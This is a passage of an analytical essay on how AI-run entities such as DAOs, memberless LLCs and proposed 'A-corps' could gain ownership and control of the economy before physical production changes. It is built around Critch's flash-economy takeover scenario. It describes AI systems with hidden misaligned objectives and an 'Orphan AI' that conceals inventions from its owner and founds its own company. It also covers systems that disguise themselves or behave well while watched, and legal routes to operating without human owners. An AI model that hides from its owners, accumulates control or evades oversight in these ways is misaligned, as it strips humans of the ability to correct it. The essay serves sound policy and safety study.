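# How ownership and control could pass to AI-run entities faster than physical production changes

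## The flash economy story and the question it raises

A flash economy is an economy of many AI-run organisations that forms within months and escapes human control. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post published on the online forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021. In his story, AI-run organisations strike deals with almost every major company within five months and buy up real estate companies within a year. In the year after that, they start to cover the Earth with factories, and humanity dies out.

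The first half of Critch's story consists of contracts, commissions and share purchases, which computers can already complete in seconds. The second half consists of building things. In the story, both happen at machine speed, but factories, power stations and houses are currently built slowly. This raises the question of how much of the story would still happen if construction stays slow.

### The terms Critch uses

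AI safety writers call a scenario multipolar if it contains many powerful AI systems, or many actors equipped with them, and unipolar if it contains only one. They use takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to enough ability to control the fate of civilisation. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. Critch's post covers only multipolar scenarios, slow ones in its first part and fast ones in its second. The flash economy is one of the fast ones, but it only loosely fits the usual picture of a hard takeoff, in which one system improves itself. Critch's organisations do run their own AI research, but the growth in those months is mostly in their number and their trade.

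Critch preferred stories with many actors because a process can lead to the same outcome whatever any one actor does. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one walker strays or someone else takes the lead. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and competition between firms is the main example. If competition drives automation, shutting down one company or repairing one AI system achieves little, because a rival takes over.

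The organisations in the flash economy are DAOs, which do business through smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record of which many computers keep identical copies. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, compares it to a vending machine, which releases the product when someone puts in the right amount, without anyone having to approve the sale. Nobody can change the code once it is live. A car dealer could use a smart contract to transfer a digital title to the buyer as soon as the money arrives.

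A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and treasury in programs of this kind. In the ordinary version, which Ethereum's guide *What is a DAO?* describes, human members make proposals and vote on them, and the code releases the money when a vote passes. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, leaves open whether "autonomous" means that a DAO must run without human intervention or only that no small group can steer it. In 2013, some enthusiasts promoting "decentralized autonomous corporations", the idea from which DAOs grew, promised firms that would run without any human involvement.

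Critch follows the enthusiasts and adds an AI system to make the decisions, which no blockchain supplies. The DAOs in the story look for business, bargain and invest without any vote by members. Critch does not mention who owns them, if anyone does. The story doesn't depend much on the blockchain, because a company, a fund or a trust could play the same part. The wider term "AI-run entity" covers any organisation in which AI systems make the decisions in practice, whoever owns it on paper.

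An AI system has a misaligned objective when the thing it in fact pursues differs from what people want of it. Loosely speaking, each DAO in the story maximises production and exchange in its own industry. Its true objective, however, lies in a large and opaque network of numbers that training adjusted until good business came out. No one wrote that objective down. As long as pleasing people is also good business, the difference stays hidden, and it comes to light only when the DAOs no longer need to please anyone. (Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed at length over whether such systems would already be failing their own owners.)

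### The ascended economy and the production web

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had described something similar five years earlier in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). Alexander starts from a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program, and each of these decisions is profitable. Then an algorithm-run fund becomes the company's owner, and other automated firms become its customers. To show how such an economy might no longer involve people at all, Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

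When Alexander first raised the idea in a book review, many people questioned it, and Alexander thought they were right to. A human has to finance the first automated company. Even if many funds own other funds, the chain of ownership ought to end in human "stockholders of last resort" (Alexander adds, "is this right?"). An entity that answered to no human would have only as much influence as its share of the money. The remaining problem was that companies could drift from their owners' wishes. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its human owners, and each layer deviates slightly from what the one below it wants, the hundredth may do something no owner ever wished for.

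*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), an economist's reply to Alexander, added that the steel loop needs iron ore. It argued that if humans own the mines, the robots cannot multiply without human consent, and that if they multiply anyway, the fault lies in badly defined property rights. This is a good reply to the case of robots that take the ore without permission, but it is weaker if the robots can buy the mines. Shares in mining companies are for sale every trading day, and human ownership protects humans only as long as they keep the mines.

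*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an earlier work by Critch, shows most clearly why the loss would matter. People can influence an economy because it depends on them for something, such as their labour or spending. Once machines can sustain and expand an economy without people, humans lose that leverage, and any protection they still have must rest on something other than their economic usefulness.

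In Critch's slow stories, called "production web", software built to assist managers turns out to be able to replace them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years, they need no outside input. In one of the three versions managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In the original version, the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. In the third, some banks automate themselves to keep up. All three versions end with farmland, drinking water and oxygen running out.

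Critch later retold the production web story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), which traces the handover of control to two competitive pressures. Institutions automate internally to work faster, and they prefer automated partners to close deals faster. The second pressure matters more for ownership because it affects contracts before anything physical. The companies in this version still have human boards, but the board members are worried and overwhelmed, and they cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

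### The flash economy, step by step

The flash economy is a production web that forms in months. Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin later listed it as a separate scenario when they classified stories of AI takeover. The story begins when a fictional company, CoinMart, promotes its new digital currency, GasCoin, by giving away software for building DAOs that bargain in ordinary language and take their commission in GasCoin.

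| When | Deals and ownership | Physical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart launches GasCoin and releases the bargaining software | None |
| Days 30 to 60 | Five DAOs are at work by day 30 and dozens by day 60, finding business partners and brokering deals by email. Most soon bargain for computing resources to improve their methods | None beyond the use of existing computers |
| Days 90 to 120 | Many DAOs can predict how human institutions behave, the stock market included. Anonymous DAO-run news sites leak true information that makes companies readier to deal with DAOs | DAO research programs design industrial machines |
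| Day 150 | DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company | Customers enjoy a wealth of free goods and services |
| By month 6 | DAOs sign contracts with mining, construction, manufacturing and robotics companies | Construction of large, well-defended facilities begins |
| Months 6 to 12 | A DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies | Builders and robots put up 10,000 free houses a day, then 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. Robotic farms feed people |
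| Start of year 2 | A DAO brokers a disarmament deal with the heads of every nuclear-armed state | Armed drones visit some of the leaders. The nuclear arsenals go |
| Year 2 | Three DAOs divide the Earth, and the space above it, into three sectors | Factories that build more factories spread across the surface |
| The end | Humans realise that the DAO economy works against their survival | They cannot shut the factories down, and the resources they live on run out |

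Hardly anyone objects. For months only well-connected executives and surveillance agencies notice how much business passes through DAOs. When governments start to worry, they respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because everything the DAOs do looks beneficial. Homeowners who might lobby for regulation receive cars and yachts, and DAOs select the news people read.

By day 150, the DAOs have not built anything of their own. The currency, contracts and information they hold have been enough to give them a position in nearly every large business on Earth. One can also object to this speed, since five months is very little time for almost every major company to sign with a kind of partner that did not exist at the start of the year. A reviewer of the post on LessWrong found Critch's economy too efficient, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can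 turn against a firm that automates.

The physical side of the story requires much more. In Critch's account, ten carpenters with robots finish a house every six hours. Critch cites a human record of 3.5 hours, which makes six hours plausible for a single house. But a record attempt starts with the plot, permits and materials in place, and it isn't repeated the next day at ten thousand other sites. According to *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026), published by the American builders' trade association NAHB, a new single-family house in the United States took 8.8 months on average, including 1.4 months between the permit and the start of work. The remaining 7.4 months are about 900 times as long as six hours.

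The factories of year two are faster still. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more every day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, the number of factories would multiply by six daily, and one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

So the flash economy contains no slow production. Critch takes no position on "exactly how fast" the story could be made to run in reality. The post's advice to researchers is to begin with fast stories, which are easier to spell out in technical terms, and then see what changes when humans carry out some of the steps more slowly. Slowing down production alone is a version of that exercise. Every deal in the table up to day 150 can stay, since none depends on a new building. The purchase of the real estate companies can also stay if the money is available. The houses, farms, fortified plants and self-copying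 factories are delayed by years or drop out.

That leaves an odd situation that Critch never describes. AI-run entities own or direct a large part of the economy, yet the economy looks as it did the year before, with the same mines and power stations and mostly the same people working in them.

### A house that sells in a day

A house sale illustrates a few definitions that make this situation easier to discuss. Suppose a family takes one day to buy a new house that took 8.8 months to build.

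The signed contract is a claim, meaning a right to money or goods that someone else must honour. The family can demand the house, and the builder can demand payment. If a bank lends the family the money, it has a claim on them. Shares, bonds, deposits and tokens are claims too.

When the family gets the keys, they acquire a control right, which is the power to decide how to use an asset or run an organisation. They can rent out the house, rebuild it or leave it empty. Shareholders use control rights when they vote their shares or appoint directors. The same party often holds both a claim and a control right, but not always. The bank, for example, has a claim but can't decide what colour the family paints the kitchen.

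The house and the shelter it provides are output, the goods and services that people make and use. If the house changes owners ten times in a month, the transfers create ten rounds of claims but do not produce another house.

Now suppose an investor buys the building firm itself and wants it to build flats instead. The investor is in charge from the day of the purchase, but the crews have houses to finish and the flats need plots, plans and permits, so the first flats might be finished a year later. That delay is the production lag, the time between a change in who owns or directs an asset and a change in what gets built or produced.

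Claims to output can also be sold before the output is finished. Roughly four in ten of the houses built for sale and completed in 2025 had a buyer before they were finished. NAHB reports that 12.3% had a buyer before construction started and another 29.3% got one during construction.

The production lag applies only to new things. A power station that took ten years to build can change owners within a day. Slow construction therefore limits what AI-run entities could add to the world within a year, but does not by itself limit how much of the existing world could pass to them through the financial and legal layer. This layer consists of the claims, contracts, registers and control rights attached to physical things.

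### Four steps from claims to lost control

In Critch's story, humans go extinct because land, water and air are exhausted, which takes a great deal of physical production. With production slow, extinction cannot arrive in year two, but disempowerment might. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose the ability to steer what happens to them and to the resources they depend on. A change of ownership could conceivably cause this while every factory stays as it is, but four things would have to be true.

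1. AI-run entities can hold claims. Critch's DAOs have GasCoin from the start, and for that a blockchain is enough. To own a controlling stake in a real estate company, an entity also needs a share register that lists it, or lists someone acting for it, and courts that will back the entry.

2. They can acquire many claims quickly. This takes purchasing power as well as speed. In the story the money comes from commissions and then from the stock market. Alexander's remark applies here, that entities outside human ownership would count for no more than their share of the money.

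3. Their claims give them control of physical things and of people. A share certificate does not dig ore. Managers, workers, suppliers and in the last resort the police have to act on what the new owner wants.

4. Humans cannot undo the transfer, or will not. Often they can. In the "flash crash" of 2010, as Critch and Russell recount, trading algorithms from many firms knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, and people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

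The thesis fails if any one of the four is false. Slow production casts the most doubt on the last. In Critch's story, humans at first do not want to stop the DAOs, which are giving them houses. Later they want to but cannot, because the DAOs' facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. Both obstacles depend on construction that takes only months in the story. At the pace of real construction, the free houses would come late and the defended facilities later still, so something other than new buildings would have to keep humans from taking their property back in the meantime.

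## How an AI-run entity can own property and sign contracts

When an AI-run entity buys a real estate company, the share register cannot list the AI system as the owner, because only legal persons can own things. A legal person is anyone or anything that can have rights and duties. This includes human beings and companies, which can own land, sign contracts and defend lawsuits, but not software. According to *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), everything an AI agent does today depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. If an agent orders a lorry, the lorry belongs to whoever the agent was acting for.

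An AI system can control property without owning it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who assigns market research, a product prototype and an investor pitch to three AI agents and lets them work unsupervised. The agents may have to buy data, license patents, sign a deal with the investors and perhaps sue a supplier. Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and courts in these ways even though they are not legal persons. They need only a legal owner that acts on their decisions, and there are several ways to arrange one.

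| Arrangement | Legal owner | Who decides | Who is liable | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human delegates everything | The human | The AI system | The human, though perhaps not for what nobody could foresee | The human can withdraw access at any time |
| A company or trust with a nominal human | The company, or the trustee | The AI system, while a human signs | The company; the human too, if they neglect their duties | The human can refuse to sign |
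| A limited liability company without members | The company | The AI system, under the company's founding agreement | The company, up to what it owns | The company may dissolve after 90 days, and banks want to know who is behind it |
| A DAO registered as a company | The registered company | The DAO's code and whoever controls the votes | The company | It must meet the state's conditions |
| An unregistered DAO | Unclear, possibly the members together | The same | Possibly each member personally | It has no legal name to put in a land or share register |
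| A crypto wallet whose key the AI system holds | Unclear | The AI system | Whoever deployed the system, if anyone can find them | It works only for assets on a blockchain |

### A human who signs

In the simplest arrangement, an owner gives an AI agent access to a bank account and a brokerage account and stops supervising it. The owner still legally owns everything in the accounts, but it is less clear who is liable when the agent does damage. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or prevent. Someone who employs a human agent is normally liable only for what the agent had real or apparent authority to do. It is hard to tell what an AI agent has authority to do if its only instruction was to make a million dollars, so the owner could end up with all of its profits and only some of its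 losses.

A company adds a layer between the owner and the property. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, or human being, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) finds the same limit across American jurisdictions. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, shareholders can abolish the board if they all agree. Control then passes to the shareholders, who may be other companies, but those companies also have human managers.

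So a corporation needs a human, but that human may have very little to do. Boards can delegate the running of the business, and directors may rely on their subordinates as long as they do so in good faith. Fagan expects directors to be able to rely on software in the same way. The board of a company that offers automated tax advice might at first have specialists check the program's work. Once the program is better than the specialists, the directors might meet their duty by making sure that someone has installed the latest update, just as nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator's results by hand.

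In a trust, the trustee holds property for the benefit of others and can follow an AI system's advice on what to buy and sell. But the trustee still owes duties to the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustee neglects them.

Outsiders may not notice that such a company is AI-run or learn who owns it. The founder of a limited liability company in Delaware or Wyoming has to name a registered agent to receive legal papers, but doesn't have to name the owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that companies created in the United States are currently exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government. Banks, however, must have procedures that give them a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. A careful lender also looks up the company and contacts its managers, but a nominal director with a passport can pass that check.

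The arrangement that matters most for Critch's story is a company with one compliant human director. Such a company can hold shares, land and bank deposits under existing law. Its weakness is that the director can stop signing, and the owners can replace the director.

### The company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that the human could leave altogether. The argument depends on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American business form. Its owners are called members, and they write an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions. The construction has three steps:

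1. A human founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The human withdraws.

Bayern's construction results in a legal person that owns property, has no human members or managers, and is bound to follow software. In Wyoming, for example, the software could not be a member or manager itself, because the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act and Close LLC Supplement* (2021) defines both as a "person". The construction avoids this problem by leaving both positions empty.

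It is doubtful whether such a company can last. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state laws, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Fagan sets out the argument that founders can opt out of this rule. The act's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot change includes dissolution for fraud, illegality and oppression, but not the 90-day rule, and a common principle of interpretation treats such an omission as deliberate. New York's statute comes closer to open permission, since it allows an LLC without members to continue for 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

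The argument is clever, but a court could easily reject it. The legislators who wrote these lists were thinking of small firms whose last owner had died or left, and their silence is weak evidence that they meant to allow permanent companies with no members. It's also unclear who is party to the operating agreement once no members remain. Fagan lays out the argument in a footnote but is more cautious in the main text, describing entities without human managers as "likely prohibited" and their lawfulness after the 90 days as uncertain. The argument looks even weaker for partnerships. Two people could form one, bind it to a program and leave, but the law defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons.

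Even if the courts accepted a memberless LLC, it would have trouble opening a bank account, because it would have no managing member for the bank to identify. A legislature could also close the loophole with a short amendment.

However, a 90-day rule that gives a family firm time to find an heir offers little protection against an entity that can reorganise itself in an afternoon. Ninety days is a long time in a flash economy. Critch's DAOs go from nothing to predicting the stock market in about that time. A memberless company might also sell its assets to a newly founded one on day 89.

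### DAOs and wallets

The DAO, Critch's own choice, can be registered as a company, which lawyers call giving it a legal wrapper. Wyoming lets a DAO become an LLC if it meets certain conditions, and Tennessee has a similar law. Arbel and colleagues see these statutes as a precedent because both states accept that a legal entity can govern itself through secure software instead of human managers. Once registered, the DAO can own property off the blockchain, and anyone it harms can sue the company.

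A DAO without a wrapper is riskier for its members. If two or more people run a business for profit as co-owners, American law can treat them as partners even if they never registered anything or meant to form a partnership. Partners are personally liable for the business's debts. If the DAO has no human members, there are no partners under this reasoning, so there is no owner and no one to sue.

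A program can open a crypto wallet without proving anyone's identity. It generates a pair of matching numbers: a public one that works like an account number, and a private key that authorises payments. Xu regards such wallets as the way for AI agents to become independent of people, and describes how two agents could do business. The first locks a payment in a smart contract, and the second delivers a computation with a mathematical proof that it is correct. The contract releases the money only after checking the proof, so the agents can trade even though neither could sue the other.

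An agent with a wallet could earn money, pay for its own computing and keep running indefinitely without a sponsor. But a smart contract can only check things like a proof of computation, not whether a builder laid the foundations properly. A blockchain entry for a house has value only if the land registry and the courts honour it, and they deal with legal persons. Bayern has pointed out that banks could also let anyone who knows a password operate an account, with no owner's name attached. Identity rules prevent this, and a legislature could relax or tighten them.

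The arrangements that involve humans least give access to the fewest kinds of property. An AI system with its own wallet needs nobody's signature but can hold only digital assets, while a company with a human director can hold almost anything.

### What the law could do with an AI system that has no owner

Fagan asks what should happen if an AI system starts a business that nobody told it to start. In the article's main example, Parent, Inc. builds a program, Orphan AI, that searches patent databases for inventions that would connect existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds several, keeps them from Parent, and sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., to sell medical diagnostic software based on them. The software makes a great deal of money.

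Under present law, Orphan AI could not found the company, because a corporation needs human directors and an LLC without members is at best temporary. Fagan then supposes that the law has changed and asks who would own Orphan, Inc. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent created without human instructions. He thinks leaving such agents untaxed would be a bad idea, since people could renounce ownership of their AI systems, keep using them and pay no tax.

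Fagan argues that Parent owns everything under an old doctrine called accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected with. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and crops belong to the owner of the soil. None of these precedents fits exactly. Unlike a calf, which needs its mother, Orphan AI can work perpetually and far from its maker. David Hume listed separate and independent existence among the reasons for treating one part of a thing as the more important, which might favour Orphan. Fagan settles the question on economic grounds, arguing that companies will invest less in AI systems if they can't keep what the systems produce.

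Accession cannot identify an owner if nobody can trace the system to its maker. The maker may have lost track of it, or may have hidden the connection to avoid taxes and lawsuits. If the system runs on one firm's private server, Fagan would still give it to that firm. If it has moved to a large cloud provider, Fagan would apply the rule of first possession, which also governs wild animals, and give it to the first person who gains decrypted access to the code. The government could offer bounties for harmful systems and for those that would cost more to catch than they are worth. American law on computer intrusion would have to change first, because it forbids the hacking that a capture might require.

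On this analysis, an AI system that escapes its owner becomes something other people may take, rather than an owner itself. This helps answer the worry that unowned entities could lawfully accumulate wealth just because nobody has a claim on them. But legal title to a program is worth little if nobody can find the program, and Fagan accepts that a malicious system could disguise itself as ordinary traffic or behave well when it might be watched. Anyone who captured the code would also need the keys to the system's wallets to reach the money.

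### Registration, personhood and the A-corp

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways a state could deliberately fit AI agents into the law, without choosing between them. It could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, which keeps a human or a human-run firm responsible for everything the agent does. However, courts are reluctant to punish people for what they couldn't foresee. Or the state could make agents legal persons, as it did with corporations. An agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize to compensate people who win judgments against it.

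Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. They designed it because nobody knows how to count AI agents. One assistant can make 17 copies of itself, consult another company's model and hire cheaper programs that are deleted before anyone investigates. A victim has to find the human behind the agents, which Arbel and colleagues call the problem of thin identity. A court that wants to deter the AI systems themselves also faces the problem of thick identity: it has to know which systems share a goal, because a fine on one does not deter another with different aims.

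An A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It works as follows:

- The founders must disclose who owns it. A later change of ownership takes effect only when someone records it publicly, as with land.
- The owner gives an AI manager a private key. Whoever holds the key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
- The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to approve purchases of up to $100, and can revoke them.
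- A public register lists the A-corp's keys, so a bank or supplier can check in a fraction of a second whether an agent may do what it is trying to do.
- Whatever an agent does with valid credentials counts as the act of the A-corp, which can't plead that some subordinate program exceeded its powers.

The owners have limited liability, so they can normally lose only what they put in. Courts could reach the owners' other assets if the owners gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues expect some people to adopt the form voluntarily and others to prefer staying anonymous. They therefore think the law should eventually require A-corps for AI agents that deal with the public, and require businesses to check the credentials.

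Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone having to look inside the AI systems. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, and it may lose both if it gives the key to a system with a different goal. It therefore has a reason to share broad powers only with systems that have the same goal. A-corps whose managers choose badly run out of money. The survivors behave like single agents, and a court can influence them by taking their assets. The argument resembles the usual one about firms and competition and has the same weakness, which is that a badly organised A-corp can do a lot of harm before it goes bankrupt.

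One worry is that the surviving A-corps would be very good at accumulating property. Arbel and colleagues consider two forms of this objection. In the first, an AI system behaves well until it is rich enough to misbehave. They reply that an A-corp's wealth is at least visible and open to seizure, and that an AI system with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less to gain from breaking the law. In the second, nothing goes wrong inside any single A-corp, but together they come to control much of the economy. They reply that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and without A-corps they may well go to the few companies that build the technology. States can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters can ban AI systems from critical sectors, tie the permitted size of an A-corp to its record, or require a variety of training methods so that A-corps don't all have the same goals.

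This reply shows that A-corps are compatible with human control, but not that they would preserve it. Taxes and size limits work only if legislators want them and officials can enforce them. In Critch's story, governments are slow to act because the DAOs' gifts please everyone, and a register of owners would not have made them act sooner.

Ownership is the stronger safeguard. Every A-corp has an identifiable human owner, which would restore the "stockholders of last resort" Alexander was looking for. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who finds the AI manager pursuing its own aims can take all the money out as dividends and close the entity. But an owner is less inclined to interfere the better the A-corp performs. They note that the owner of a profitable A-corp might sensibly let the AI system spend some of the assets on its own aims, as a kind of salary.

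### Where lawmakers have ruled out AI personhood

The American states that have addressed AI personhood have mostly moved to rule it out. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill to do the same by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri at the end of June. In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a similar bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

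Sources disagree about the status of a Tennessee bill that excludes AI systems from the definition of a natural person. In late April it was awaiting the governor's signature, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review still described it as pending two months later, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of such bills in twelve states, counts it among four that have passed. Under the bill, Tennessee would refuse to treat an AI system as a human being but would still allow a DAO to register as a legal entity, and the two laws would not contradict each other.

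Supporters mainly cite liability, since they don't want a company to blame an accident on its software. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, a sponsor of the Oklahoma bill told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Critics object mainly that the bills are permanent. The Regulatory Review notes that none of them expires or provides for a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging Utah's law in court.

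Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood would do little to stop an AI-run company. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". But it expressly exempts corporations and other business entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022, so a company keeps its legal status even if its human director follows an AI system's advice. *Ohio Bill Aims to Prohibit AI Programs from Legal Personhood* (Manning, 2025) describes a bill that would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or holding management roles. A human manager could still ask an AI system what to do and then do it. An A-corp might have more difficulty in Idaho, because it would be a new kind of entity that the exemption doesn't cover.

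State bans also have limited reach because American states generally recognise companies formed in other states. A company that one state permits can usually do business in others.

The best-known proposal outside the United States came from the European Parliament, which suggested in 2017 that the law might treat some robots as "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. The European Union has not enacted the idea.

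### Businesses that AI systems have run

In practice, AI systems have run small businesses that human firms owned. The best-documented case is Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025. For about a month, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

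Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better business software and another AI system acting as chief executive, the business largely stopped losing money and expanded to New York and London. People still did the physical work and had to catch legal mistakes. At one point the AI systems were ready to agree on a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures.

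Andon Labs had also built Vending-Bench, a simulation that removes the physical work. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to find suppliers and set prices for months of simulated time. In the first published results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while a human who tried it once ended with about $840. But the models were unreliable, and all of them had runs that failed, often because the agent misread a delivery date and never recovered.

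The models in these tests are several generations old, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what an AI system could manage now. The legal arrangements are more informative. Claude could choose what the office shop sold, but Anthropic owned the stock and the money, bore the legal responsibility, and could have closed the shop at any time.

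## Where an AI-run entity's purchasing power would come from

A company with one compliant director may lawfully buy a mine or a block of flats, but it needs the money to do so. Claude's office shop lost more than a fifth of its money in a month, whereas Critch's DAOs start with almost nothing and within a year one of them can afford controlling stakes in many major real estate companies. An AI-run entity could get that much money by trading, charging commission on other people's deals, earning higher returns on its capital than human investors do, or getting investors to pay more for its shares or tokens.

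Slow construction limits all four sources. If mines, farms and factories produce about as much this year as last year, there are hardly any new goods for a newly rich entity to buy. Its gains must come from somebody else's loss or from revaluation, a change in what people will pay for claims to future output. A trading profit is usually another trader's loss, and a commission comes out of a client's income. Revaluation is different because a share can double in price without anyone becoming poorer that day.

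### Trading profits

The obvious advantage of an AI system in a market is speed. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured what speed alone is worth. When a share price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on others for an instant, and fast traders race to accept them before the people who made them can cancel. Ordinary market data show only who won these races, so the economists obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including failed ones, to identify the losers as well.

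Each of the hundred largest British stocks had 537 such races a day on average. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in stock markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year. At that rate, an entity that won every race would need 29 years to earn the roughly $146 billion that AOL's purchase of Time Warner cost in 2000. Exchanges could also abolish the races by collecting orders for a moment and executing them together, which would remove the advantage of arriving first.

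Good predictions ought to be worth more than speed, and Critch's DAOs can predict the stock market by day 120. But large orders move prices, an effect traders call price impact, and this limits the profit from a correct prediction. Suppose a company has a billion shares priced at $100, and an AI system works out that they are really worth $110. The company is undervalued by $10 billion. If every 10 million shares the system buys raise the price by $2, the price reaches $110 after 50 million shares, and the system has no reason to buy more. It has paid $105 per share on average, so its profit is $250 million, a fortieth of the $10 billion undervaluation.

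For this reason some of the most successful funds stop growing. Renaissance Technologies, a firm that trades by statistical models, has for years paid out the profits of its Medallion fund to keep the fund from growing much beyond about $10 billion. Its edge on each trade is small. Aquilina and colleagues quote its former co-head Robert Mercer as saying the firm was right 50.75% of the time. An edge that small can earn billions over millions of trades, but it disappears if each trade is large enough to move the price.

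Critch's DAOs would also be trading against each other. There are dozens of them by day 60, and if one can predict a price, others can too. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about inequality after full automation written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell expects private trading knowledge to bring extra returns early on and then lose its value. The essay gives the example of the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day but would be no better than anyone else at directing an AI system now. The early period could still be long enough for Critch's story, which takes months. But other people would have to keep losing very large sums to the same few entities without withdrawing their money.

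### Commissions

In Critch's story, the first income comes from brokering deals, which can create value even with no new buildings. If a DAO finds a tenant for an empty warehouse, the warehouse becomes useful again, and the owner can pay a fee and still be better off. So output can rise in the short run as far as better matching of existing machines, buildings and workers allows.

At a commission of 1%, a DAO would have to broker $14.6 trillion of deals, more than two-fifths of annual US output, to earn enough to buy Time Warner. Competition should push the commission down towards the cost of the computing, because CoinMart gives the bargaining software away and a client who dislikes one DAO's fee can switch to another or set up its own.

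In the story, the DAOs take their commission in GasCoin, so every client must first buy some, and demand for the coin rises as more business passes through DAOs. Anyone who already holds GasCoin gains from the rising price, even if the commissions are tiny. Most of the income from brokering would then come from the increased value of coins already held.

### Higher returns, compounded

AI-run entities that invest better than humans would eventually overtake them in wealth. How long that takes depends only on their starting share of wealth and the gap between the two growth rates. Let s be the share of all wealth that AI-run entities hold. If their wealth grows at a continuous rate a and human wealth grows at a rate h, then the ratio of their wealth to human wealth, s/(1−s), is multiplied by e^((a−h)t) over t years.

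For an AI-run entity to go from 0.1% of all wealth to half, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's has to rise from 1 to 999 to 1 to 1. The natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so the time this takes is about 6.9 divided by the difference between the two growth rates.

| Gap between the growth rates | From 0.1% of wealth to half | From 1% of wealth to half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 138 years | 92 years |
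| 20 points a year | 35 years | 23 years |
| 100 points a year | 7 years | 4.6 years |
| 690 points a year | 1 year | 8 months |

A gap of 20 points sustained for 35 years would already be an exceptional record for an investor. With a gap of 100 points, the entities' wealth would multiply by 2.7 every year relative to everyone else's. To complete the shift in one year, it would have to multiply by a thousand.

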